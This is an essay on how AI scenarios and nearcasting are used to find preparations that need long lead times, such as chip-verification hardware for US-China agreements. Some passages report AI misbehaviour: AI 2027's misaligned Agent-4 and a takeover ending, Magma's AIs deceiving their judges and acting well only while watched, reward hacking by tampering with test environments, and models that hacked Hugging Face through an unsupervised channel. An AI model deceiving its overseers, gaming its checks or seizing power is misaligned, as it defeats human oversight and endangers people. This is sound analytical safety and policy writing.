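# How detailed scenarios of the transition to advanced AI are used to find actions that must be prepared in advance

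## What a scenario is, and how one about advanced AI is built

In the study of advanced AI, a scenario is a specific, step-by-step account of one way the coming years could go. One reason researchers write scenarios is to find out which safety measures work only if people start them years before they are needed.

If the United States and China agreed to slow AI development, neither government would be likely to hold back its own companies for long unless it could check that the other was doing the same. This checking is called verification. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), it would have to confirm that each side's AI chips are doing what that side declares, and that there are no undeclared chips doing something else.

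Some of this verification needs no new technology. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras, and whistleblowers and spies can supply information, as they always have. It is harder to check what a data centre is computing without gaining access to the secret model that runs there. Many of the devices proposed for this (sensors, network taps, security features inside the chip) do not exist yet or have never been tested against a determined cheat. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed the options and found that the vast majority need years of research and development, so a government that waits until it wants a treaty to start this work will not have the tools in time.

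*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, discovered a need for advance preparation while writing a scenario. In their draft, the United States and China agreed to a pause before either had a "superhuman coder", an AI that can take over the programming work in AI research. The forecasters then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story and changed their recommendations for the present. Someone who knew the verification literature could have identified this need without a scenario, but the scenario added a deadline. The tools had to work by the day the agreement was signed, so someone had to start building them well before then.

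### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast is a statement of how probable an event is or when it will probably happen. An example, with an invented number, is "There is a 10 percent chance that Washington and Beijing sign a pause by the end of 2029." In 2030, anyone can look up whether they signed.

A scenario about the same pause would describe the events in order. An AI-run cyberattack frightens both governments in the spring, envoys meet in the summer, the Chinese side refuses to let inspectors into two military sites, and so on until the deal goes through or collapses. The writer does not claim that this is the most likely course of events.

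A plan sets out what somebody should do, for example paying for prototype sensors this year, trying them in one data centre next year, and having trained inspectors the year after.

A sensible plan probably needs both the story and the 10 percent estimate. A government can learn from the story that inspectors will need sensors, but it needs the estimate to judge whether a treaty is likely enough to justify the expense.

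Scenarios also differ in purpose. A descriptive scenario depicts what its authors expect to happen, while a prescriptive one depicts people carrying out its authors' recommendation and what happens next. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025) is descriptive. Its successor, the group's *AI 2040* (July 2026), is prescriptive, "a recommendation, not a prediction".

### How soon, and how fast

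Transformative AI is AI that can cause a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. Many people who expect it soon think it will come through an intelligence explosion, in which AI capability grows rapidly because AI systems are doing the AI research. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and it may be fast or slow.

When takeoff starts and how fast it goes are separate questions, but the answers are probably linked. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains why in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). If AI systems take over all coding within a year, they will have needed fairly little extra computing power and few new algorithms to get there, which suggests that the remaining distance to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) is short too. An early takeoff would therefore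 tend to be a fast one, which makes it harder to prepare.

People disagree about how much time is left, and the disagreement sharpened in the second half of 2026. In a July letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. According to IFP, a think tank that assessed the letter, one of its premises is that the companies are close to fully automating AI research. That same month, Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. If that premise and Alexander's estimate are both right, there is little or no time to spare in getting the technology ready before AI research is fully automated.

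A commentary of 5 August, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), disputes the need to wait at all. It argues that the two countries could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Scher and Thiergart had already acknowledged that, given enough political will, access can often substitute for technology. But a government that lets a rival's inspectors read its companies' code reveals much of what it was trying to protect, and Baker and colleagues consider only methods that could keep models and code confidential. The commentary may well be right that a first agreement could start early, but the technology would still affect how much access each side is willing to give.

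The time after an agreement is signed may also be limited. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, published in November, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. AI capability is frozen but computing power keeps growing, so a country that secretly continues development reaches the frozen frontier sooner, and the other has less time to respond. Cooperation is sustainable as long as the monitoring needed to deter this costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In Gan's worked example, this holds for 18.9 months. Safety research that both countries match and verify extends it to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. The inputs are assumptions, so these figures are not forecasts, but the model shows that developing cheaper monitoring in advance could make a later pause last longer. As late as 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues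 (2026) were still exploring, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, what the two countries could and could not achieve by cooperating on verification.

### Scenario writing before AI

The use of scenarios predates the study of advanced AI. Herman Kahn worked through imagined nuclear wars step by step in the 1950s as a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. He and Anthony Wiener later defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events constructed to draw attention to causal processes and decision points. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) still starts from that definition. The decision points matter most for preparation because they are where someone in the story could have acted differently.

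The oil company Shell made the method famous in business. In the early 1970s its planners, among them Pierre Wack, wrote several stories about the future of oil. In some, the producing states restricted supply, while in another, growth continued without a crisis. When the embargo came in October 1973, Shell's leadership had already worked through a disruption of that sort. The planners had not forecast the embargo, since their stories allowed equally for a calm decade, but they had made sure that managers had thought about both possibilities.

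Abdelwahed and colleagues list this tradition's usual criteria for a good scenario. A scenario should be plausible, meaning that it could happen, even if it is unlikely. It should also be internally consistent, be relevant to the decision at hand, and challenge what the organisation already expects. The scenarios in a set should differ in structure rather than be variations on one base case. Planners in this tradition do not rank scenarios by probability.

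Using several scenarios is meant to reduce anchoring, the habit of letting a first estimate govern all later ones. Brookings (2020) warns that anchoring is more likely when people plan from a single scenario. However, according to Abdelwahed and colleagues, the evidence that scenario planning counters such biases is mixed.

The best-known scenarios about AI depart from Shell's practice on this point. In August 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published a blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", which tried to predict the next five years of AI in a single story. He had meant to continue to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can) and beyond, but "chickened out", as he put it when he introduced the next scenario for the AI Futures Project. In the 2021 post, which made his name, he predicted large American restrictions on chip exports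 and training runs costing $100 million, more than a year before ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of the post's errors. The export controls came in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as he had predicted, and the rise he expected in AI-written propaganda did not happen. Scott Alexander, who wrote that list, judged the post basically right, but he was working with Kokotajlo by then and so was not an independent judge.

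OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which produced the sequel.

### How the authors wrote *AI 2027*

The story opens in mid-2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads its Chinese rival, DeepCent, by some months. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. Early in 2027 its models come close to automating all coding, and China steals the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Over the rest of the year, each generation of AI helps build a better one. By the autumn, researchers have found signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers tried to give it. Somebody leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government people must then decide whether to slow down or keep racing, with DeepCent two months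 behind.

AI 2027 differs from ordinary fiction mostly in that it keeps track of quantities. For example, it tracks OpenBrain's research speed with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5, the value for early 2026, means that the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers only algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress; the other half comes from more computing power. It also measures speed relative to research without AI. At a multiplier of 100, work that would have taken ordinary researchers five to ten years takes 18 to 37 days, and after that the AI systems run into the same diminishing returns that the humans would have met.

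Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy organisation, joined about six months later, Romeo Dean worked on computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them readable. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next one, and so on until they reached an ending, and then they scrapped everything and did it again. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.

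Lifland argues that a descriptive scenario should include some unlikely events, because a story built from the most likely event at each step will be too calm as a whole. Suppose that every month there is a 3 percent chance of something extraordinary. An author who always chooses the most likely outcome will write three uneventful years, yet the chance of 36 months passing without a single shock is 0.97 to the power of 36, or about one in three. Lifland thinks the authors probably still put in too few wild events.

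For other details, the authors had to choose one possibility from many without much confidence in it. Lifland recalls that they gave perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the hypothesis they chose about the AI's eventual goals. A reader who objects to that detail may well be right and still accept the general shape of the story, for which the authors tried to write what they thought most likely.

The authors first wrote the "race" ending, which seemed most plausible to them. In it, the committee carries on, and the AI systems come to run everything and in 2030 kill almost all humans with a bioweapon. The authors then returned to the committee's decision and wrote a "slowdown" branch, in which OpenBrain uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer way of building AI, and people stay in control. They added this branch partly because a single ending would have made them look more certain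 than they were. They do not recommend what happens in either branch.

The second ending relies on luck. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors spent a while on a version that would still end well if two or three months were too short to solve alignment (the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend). They could not write one that seemed realistic, because the geopolitical assumptions were too hard to make. That may reflect the limits of a few writers' imagination. But the writers got stuck at the same point in the later draft about a US–China pause, where they could at least name one thing that was missing.

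### The numbers behind the story, and why 2027

Alongside the scenario, the project published research supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. For computing power, the authors more or less built the models first and then wrote the story from the results. The supplement on goals began as the list of hypotheses from which they chose. The work on timelines and takeoff came later. It influenced the spacing of some milestones, but Lifland describes it as mainly an explanation of the authors' reasoning. Moving the story by a year, or making takeoff twice as slow, would have required a lot of rewriting.

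The timelines supplement starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled human would need. The forecasters extend the trend in time horizons, guess what horizon would amount to fully automated coding, and estimate the time from there to AGI.

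A lot depends on how the trend bends. If every doubling of the horizon takes as long as the last, growth is exponential. Lifland thinks that it should eventually be faster than that, because an AI better than people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, and a plain exponential never gets there. Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Then all the doublings together, infinitely many of them, take 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 months. With a shrinkage of 1 percent the sum is 6/(1 − 0.99) = 600 months, which is fifty years instead of five. (Lifland's team generally counts in computing power and algorithmic efficiency rather than in months, but the arithmetic works the same way.)

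So the date is very sensitive to a number that nobody can measure well. Lifland set it partly by fitting past data and partly by judging how the increase in difficulty from a 100-year task to a 500-year task compares with the increase from a one-minute task to a five-minute task. In the original model, he gave exponential growth a 45 percent chance, faster growth 45 percent and slower growth 10 percent. He counts the difficulty of choosing the curve among the method's biggest limitations.

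When work on the scenario began in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027, meaning he gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by then. By publication, his median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. But 2027 was still their mode, the year they thought most likely.

The most likely year for AGI falls before the median year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose someone gives AGI a 12 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 43 percent spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the probabilities add up to only 47 percent by the end of 2028, so the median falls in 2029. Kokotajlo's team kept the story's dates partly for this reason and partly, as Alexander admits, because it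 "would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

The choice has some merit as a way of finding out what must be ready early. A measure that takes three years to build, started in April 2025, would be ready in time if AGI came in 2031 but too late if it came in 2027, so only the faster scenario would show the problem. But the choice also caused confusion about what the authors believed. Several newspapers later compared the old most likely year with the project's new medians and reported the whole difference as a change of mind. On 22 November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario's introduction to say that they do not know exactly when AGI will be built.

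## Nearcasting: assuming that advanced AI arrives in a world like today's

In 2022, almost three years before *AI 2027*, Holden Karnofsky tried a different way of dealing with uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive. Karnofsky was then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. He believed that AI could make this the most important century in human history, but he could name only a few actions that would clearly help, because many actions that help under one theory of the future do harm under another.

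Suppose a donor can pay for a careful AI company to pull ahead of its rivals. In what Karnofsky calls the competition frame, it matters most who builds advanced AI, so the money does good. In the caution frame, it matters most that developers coordinate and nobody feels forced to rush, so the same money may do harm by speeding up the race. Karnofsky thinks people overrate the competition frame, according to *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, a response to his work. But to choose well, the donor would need to know how likely AI is to be misaligned and how close the race will be, which in 2022 meant making predictions about a technology that might have been decades away.

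Karnofsky's answer was nearcasting, which means trying to answer strategic questions about transformative AI by assuming that it arrives in a world much like today's. He adapted the word from "nowcasting". The website FiveThirtyEight used to publish a "Now-Cast", an estimate of who would win a US election held that day. This is easier than predicting the real result because the forecaster can ignore anything that might happen before polling day. Karnofsky thought imagining transformative AI today went a bit too far, so he allowed the world to change slightly first.

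The comparison with polling makes nearcasting look slightly more testable than it is, because pollsters can check their polls against the election result, whereas a nearcaster may never see the imagined situation occur.

### The Magma scenario

*How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) takes most of its assumptions from Ajeya Cotra's analysis of how the training methods of the time could lead to an AI takeover. In the scenario, the leaders of a fictional company, Magma, have good reason to think that they can build transformative AI within about a year, and they have not already built it without noticing.

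Magma trains its AI by "human feedback on diverse tasks". Roughly, people give the AI a thumbs up when they approve of what it has done and a thumbs down when they don't, over a very wide range of tasks, until it is good at earning approval. But an AI can also earn approval by fooling the people who judge it. If they catch it and mark it down, it may learn to behave well only while they could still stop it. Karnofsky assumes for the scenario that, without special measures, this method would produce AI systems that try to overpower humanity, and that testing would not easily reveal this.

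Magma can afford some delay. It can release a system 6 to 24 months later than it otherwise would, for the sake of safety, without a competitor releasing a similar but less safe one in the meantime. This could be because Magma is well ahead in money, talent or algorithms, or because its closest competitors are about as cautious as it is. (In *AI 2027* the leading company has two months.)

Otherwise the world has changed little. AI has many new commercial uses, but it cannot yet fully automate science and technology. The world economy is not growing by more than 30 percent a year, roughly ten times today's rate, and AI does not yet let anyone overpower everyone else. Models still learn by trial and error, and their developers know little about what goes on inside them.

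### What the company and the agency should do

Magma has to weigh two dangers. Its own AI may turn out to be misaligned, which Karnofsky calls "action risk". If Magma holds back, somebody less careful may release a dangerous system instead, which he calls "inaction risk". Magma should therefore try to avoid causing a catastrophe itself and to make it less likely that others cause one.

Karnofsky suggests that Magma use several partial protections for its own systems, since he does not think any one of them is reliable. Magma could split a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. It could have AI systems look for flaws and deception in one another's work, and train them on artificial situations in which they seem to have a chance to seize power. It could also use deliberately limited AI, such as systems rewarded for plans people approve of and rarely or never for results.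 It should keep testing whether these protections work and, if the danger remains, use the evidence to argue for slowing AI development everywhere. Karnofsky concludes that the risk is "serious but not inevitable".

*Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (Karnofsky, 2022) adds a fictional agency, IAIA, to deal with other developers. Its name is modelled on that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. IAIA tracks AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. It might be a private nonprofit, which could monitor only companies that agree to be monitored, or an international body backed by a treaty.

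At first, no AI is both powerful enough to transform the world and reliably aligned. Meanwhile, Magma works on alignment and guards its model weights. It seeks deals with other companies, possibly even a merger, to ease the pressure to race. It also publishes evidence about the risk and about which safety methods work. The agency monitors companies, checks their security and spreads useful findings. Both have to be selective about what they share, because evidence of how dangerous a model is may also help a reckless developer build one.

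Once Magma has powerful, aligned AI, it and the agency should use it to reduce the remaining danger. The AI could find and fix security holes before a misaligned system exploits them, or help track dangerous projects. Magma should also keep improving its AI so that safe systems stay ahead of unsafe ones, and share cheaper alignment methods. If these measures cannot contain other developers, Karnofsky wants the agency to recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI projects, if necessary by cyberattack or the threat of military force. Once the risk from misaligned AI is very low, the main worry is that people will use obedient AI to seize power.

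*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, December 2022) urged AI companies to practise deciding which research to publish and assessing threats, even while their models seem harmless, and to set up boards that can put safety before profit. A company that has always published everything will probably make mistakes when it first tries to be selective, and it is better to make them early. According to *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, governments can also change policy much more easily if experts have already worked out the details and are in positions to advise them. Anyone who asks a government to suppress dangerous AI should ideally have known its officials for some time, because a government that hears the warning from strangers might respond by racing harder.

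Much of this could not be done in Magma's last year. Karnofsky pictures the agency's influence as coming mainly from a reputation so good that governments follow its recommendations by default, and no agency earns that in a few months. He also mentions a speculative idea, AI chips with features that let outsiders monitor their use or shut them down. Manufacturers would have to design and sell such chips, and data centres would have to install them, before anyone could use those features.

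### Why start from a world like today's

One of Karnofsky's reasons for nearcasting is that it gives people a starting point to adjust. We know which companies lead today, how they train AI and roughly how governments behave, so it is easier to work out good actions for this world than for an unknown one. We can then ask how we expect the future to differ and whether each difference changes which actions are good. This should work if the differences are modest, but if they are large, people may adjust too little. Scenario planners try to avoid this anchoring problem by writing several stories.

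He also argues that worlds where transformative AI arrives soon deserve extra weight. A nearcast's assumptions are most likely to be true there, because the world will not have had time to change much. Those worlds also leave the least time to react, which makes earlier thought more valuable. And since most people will be taken by surprise, the few already paying attention will do a larger share of the preparation.

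The strength of this argument depends on how likely early arrival is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that transformative AI arrives soon. Work done now raises the chance of a good outcome by 5 percentage points if it does, but by only 1 point if it arrives late, because by then many other people will have worked on the problem. The expected gain is 0.2 × 5 = 1 point from early worlds and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points from late ones, so early worlds deserve slightly more effort even though they are a quarter as likely. If the chance of early arrival is only 10 percent, the gains are 0.5 and 0.9 points, and late worlds deserve more. The two gains are equal when the chance of early arrival is one in six.

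So the argument justifies giving early arrival extra weight, but how much depends on numbers that are hard to estimate. It also gets weaker as more people accept it, because the tenth group to plan for early arrival probably adds less than the first. *Broad Timelines*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters even more for the field's combined portfolio of work than for any one person's choices. The arithmetic also leaves out preparations that take too long to help if AI arrives early. Someone who thinks only about early arrival would never start them.

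Karnofsky's remaining reason for nearcasting is that it can be repeated. Every few years, somebody can ask again what to do if transformative AI is about to arrive, and compare the new answer with the old one. By contrast, someone who keeps refining a plan for AI thirty years away gets little chance to learn from events. Karnofsky thought strategists had hardly any other source of feedback, though he did not consider this one "great" or even "good". Comparing nearcasts can show that an assumption about the world was wrong, but not whether Magma's safety measures would have worked.

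### Karnofsky's own doubts

Karnofsky's main reservation was that people might be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. Most of the knowledge we rightly trust comes from observation and experiment, and he expected any nearcast "to look pretty silly in at least some respects" later. Even so, he thought people did too little of this work. He did not find the evidence against past futurists very strong, and he pointed out that many of them never attached probabilities to their predictions, as forecasters now routinely do. He also thought that a method's track record is rarely decisive, and that valuable ideas have often come from people who worked sensibly on a neglected question without an established method.

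I would not rely too heavily on that last reply, because if track records are weak evidence, they can't be much reason to trust nearcasting either.

Nearcasting depends on distinguishing the reliable parts of a scenario from those that are too specific to rely on. Karnofsky compares this to predicting the weather, where scientists can say that the world will be warmer in a few decades but not whether it will rain on a given day next month. In technology, he trusts predictions of what will be possible at a given price more than predictions of which products people will use.

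The scenario also implies a very fast takeoff, because the world has barely changed and transformative AI is only a year away. Karnofsky doubted that the real transition would be that fast, though he expected it to be faster than most people imagine. He kept the assumption because it is easier to think about a few momentous decisions than about twenty releases in a year, each slightly more capable and more dangerous than the last. He also thought, as Lifland does, that an early takeoff would tend to be fast.

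In January, Karnofsky (2023) also told a story of failure in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, and he wrote two stories of success to go with it, one with a fairly gradual takeoff and the other with a more abrupt takeoff. Both successes depend on a leading company and a monitoring organisation making many good choices. Karnofsky thought an AI takeover could be avoided even without those choices, and he put the chance of avoiding one at more than 10 percent even if the field of AI safety stopped growing.

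### The assumptions in 2026

Four years later, it is no longer hard to imagine company leaders who think that transformative AI is close. Early in 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously (*From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*). In June, he added in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could hardly produce a sensible line of code four years earlier and now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Amodei has a commercial interest in such claims, but the change in coding is real, and it is the kind of evidence that Magma's leaders would have.

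The assumption about training has broadly held up. Companies still reward models for doing well on many tasks, and Amodei's 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Dario Amodei*) covers scaling in "the current RL regime" (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). In Karnofsky's simplified picture, a person gives the reward with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Automatic tests now supply much of the reward in coding and mathematics, which his fuller account allowed for. One of his examples is an AI that tampers with its programming environment so that its code seems to work better than it does, and developers have since seen this kind of cheating in practice.

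Developers also still struggle to supervise the models they train. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes how OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board. The company discovered this access only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

The assumption that Magma could delay for at least six months without being overtaken by less responsible developers has held up least well. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules by which it manages catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification for the new version was that if it slowed down to put safety measures in place and others did not, it would fall behind and less responsible developers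 could take the lead.

Karnofsky led the development of the new policy. In the discussion of his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that political will to slow AI down as needed for safety had fallen well short of what he had hoped. He now works for Anthropic, so he is not a disinterested judge of whether the company can wait. But the scenario never required one company to have a long lead. A company could also delay if its closest competitors were equally cautious. In 2022 Karnofsky could assume the conditions for delay, but people would now have to create them, perhaps through an agreement that all the competitors could verify.

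As of late 2026, the economy is not growing by 30 percent a year, and AI has not fully automated science. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes two paths: an intelligence explosion happens while society is still much as it is now, or AI transforms the economy first. On the first path, Forethought considers it especially important to prepare to automate safety research, and thinks that preparing a coordinated slowdown may be worthwhile. On the second, AI would be a much bigger political issue by the time anyone could build AGI, and governments might struggle to keep up with industry. Today's world is closer to the first path, though AI is already a far bigger political issue than it was when Karnofsky wrote.

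IAIA does not exist, but METR does a small part of its job by reviewing companies' safety claims from outside. METR resembles the weakest version of IAIA, a nonprofit that sees only what companies show it and has no power to stop anyone.

### Which recommendations still hold

Alignment work, better security and policy groundwork never depended on a long lead, so they remain useful without one. Security probably matters more than it did in the scenario, because a company that is only slightly ahead can lose its whole advantage in one theft. Magma was to set up special safety measures during its delay, but a company that cannot count on those months needs measures that it has already tested and can add quickly to its normal training process.

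Threat assessment remains, but its form has changed. GovAI explains that under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to make the finding. Karnofsky had wanted Magma to look hard for evidence against its own models, but a real company may need outsiders to look too. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July provides for regular risk reports and external review of them.

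Deals between companies have become more important, since companies may be able to delay together when none could do so alone. Karnofsky warned that companies would have to design these deals carefully to avoid breaking antitrust law, which is a reason to start the legal work before anyone needs a deal.

The advice that Magma should stay ahead with its safe systems looks weakest. It depends on a lead that may not exist, and if several companies each believe they are Magma, they will all race. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* offers an alternative that fits the caution frame better, in which Magma would help other trusted developers align their AI and the leading companies would agree to deploy whichever system is best aligned, no matter who built it. That would work even with a small lead, but the companies would need a way to compare how well aligned their systems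 are, and they do not yet have one that rivals would be likely to trust.

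## Lead time: why some actions fail unless they are begun early

If rival AI companies don't start working out how to compare the alignment of their systems until they want a deal, the deal will be delayed, perhaps for years.

Lead time is the time between starting work on a measure and the day it takes effect. Warning time is the time between the signal that persuades decision-makers to act and the day they need the measure. If the lead time is longer than the warning time, somebody has to start before that signal arrives, or the measure will come too late.

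Suppose an AI accident in March 2029 convinces a government that it needs a treaty, and the treaty will need working sensors by March 2030. The warning time is 12 months. If the sensors take 24 months to develop and install, work on them had to begin by March 2028, a year before the accident, when most officials still saw no reason to spend the money.

Warning time starts with the signal that persuades people, which may come long after the first good evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that if each advance in AI is modest, there may never be an obvious moment when everyone agrees that something serious is happening. If a few researchers see the need five years ahead but the government sees it only one year ahead, the warning time for anything that only the government can do is one year.

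### What AI can speed up

By the time anyone needs these measures, AI may be doing much of the work, so lead times may shrink. How much they shrink depends on the kind of work. Lead time can be split into two parts:

L = F + C/s

F is the part that AI cannot speed up, such as constructing a building, negotiating with another government or waiting for an official's term to end. C is the part that AI can speed up, such as designing a chip or checking software, measured as the time it would take without AI. The speed-up is s.

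Suppose, using invented numbers, that F and C are each 18 months and s is 3. The lead time is then 18 + 18/3 = 24 months, down from 36 without AI, so twelve months' warning is still too little. Better AI would barely help, because a tenfold speed-up gives 19.8 months, and even infinitely fast AI would leave the 18 months of F.

More generally, if the warning time W is longer than F, the measure can be ready in time as long as s is at least C/(W − F). With 24 months' warning, a threefold speed-up is enough. With 20 months' warning it has to be ninefold, and with 18 or less no speed-up is enough. (Computer scientists use the same arithmetic, under the name of Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program will run on more processors.)

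The formula is a simplification because it assumes that one part follows the other. A builder can often put up the walls while engineers are still designing the equipment. If everything can run in parallel, the lead time is closer to the longer part than to the sum of the two. The speed-up would also change during the project as AI improved.

Fast AI progress may also shorten the warning time. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the scientific and political history of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after launching the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that he and his colleagues would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. At that pace, a signal that would have come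 five years before an event comes six months before it, and some of C shrinks too, but F stays the same.

F is fixed only in the sense that AI can't shorten it. Part of it comes from rules, which people can change. In a footnote, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions that the American regulator met about the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator has to give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A government could write an emergency exception to a rule like that years in advance, but an exception can't shorten the time it takes to build something.

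### When waiting for better AI fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply to people who think alignment is the only problem worth preparing for, because aligned superintelligence could solve the others. They agree that some research can wait for better AI, but describe several situations in which waiting would fail.

Some problems may arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a political leader or the head of an AI company might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. More powerful AI might later be able to find a way to restore the balance of power, but the people who had seized control would also control that AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of an AI takeover, because humans who already hold power would need to gain less to take control. Their other example, AI that damages public reasoning, is less convincing. They cite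 an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, an effect that lasted a couple of months. AI that corrects false beliefs may therefore arrive at the same time as AI that spreads them, and it is hard to predict which will have more influence.

Early rules can also set precedents. Governments are working out norms for autonomous weapons, and these may affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. But for most of that time nobody could make money from mining an asteroid, so governments had little to gain by breaking the agreement. Governments do abandon agreements when the stakes rise. The United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles in the 1987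 INF Treaty, but the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Governments might likewise abandon a norm agreed in 2027 if an intelligence explosion made asteroids valuable.

The most direct reason to begin some actions early is that they take a long time. Negotiators can take years to conclude a treaty or set up an institution, and officials need time to learn a subject before they can make good decisions about it. Terms of office also matter, because a president or chief executive who takes over shortly before an intelligence explosion may still be in charge when it ends.

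However, Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. But the missile crisis also supports the case for starting early. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial nuclear test ban about nine months after the crisis, but they had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958. The crisis probably made them more willing to sign, but the treaty drew on years of earlier work.

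Other agreements are possible only while nobody knows which country will build superintelligence first. The United States and China could promise now that whichever of them does so will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it. A country that has already won the race no longer has this reason to share.

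Whether a deal is possible depends on how much each country values a larger share and how confident it is of winning. Suppose the value of a share is its square root, so that a quarter of everything is worth half as much as all of it. A country that gives itself a probability p of winning will then accept any guaranteed share above p². If both countries put their chances at 50 percent, each will settle for a little over a quarter, and a deal is easy. At 80 percent, each will demand more than 64 percent, and no deal is possible. Overconfidence could end the opportunity for a deal long before anyone wins the race. The winner would also have to keep its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such a commitment credible is very hard, though they hope that AI itself could help.

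Early work can also change who gets help from advanced AI, and when. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the strongest publicly available models in 2025. Governments could change their purchasing rules and train staff before a crisis. Developers could collect the data a useful system will need, or decide whether an AI adviser should flatter politicians or challenge them. When AI is improving rapidly, getting help a few months sooner might mean having it before the problem arises.

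But a minister with access to an excellent AI adviser may still ignore it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials already choose human advisers partly for loyalty and shared ideology. Wider access also adds risk, since a model that helps a health ministry plan for an epidemic might help someone else cause one. MacAskill and Moorhouse want access to be as wide as possible without increasing other catastrophic risks, but that standard doesn't settle how wide access should be.

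### How long verification hardware takes

Scher and Thiergart list the verification measures that need work well before use and estimate lead times for some of them. Adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof case to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. Making new chips with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time needed to replace enough older chips. Chips that can run AI models but are useless for training them would take at least two years to develop and test, and probably longer, not counting mass production. Scher and Thiergart warn that such chips may be impossible to make.

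These are rough estimates from November 2024, made before anyone had completed such a project. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, came to a similar view of how much work remained. They judged that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but would be able to after five years of serious effort. They chose five years to compare different kinds of agreement, not to estimate the lead time, and elsewhere they write that a few years of intense work would probably be enough.

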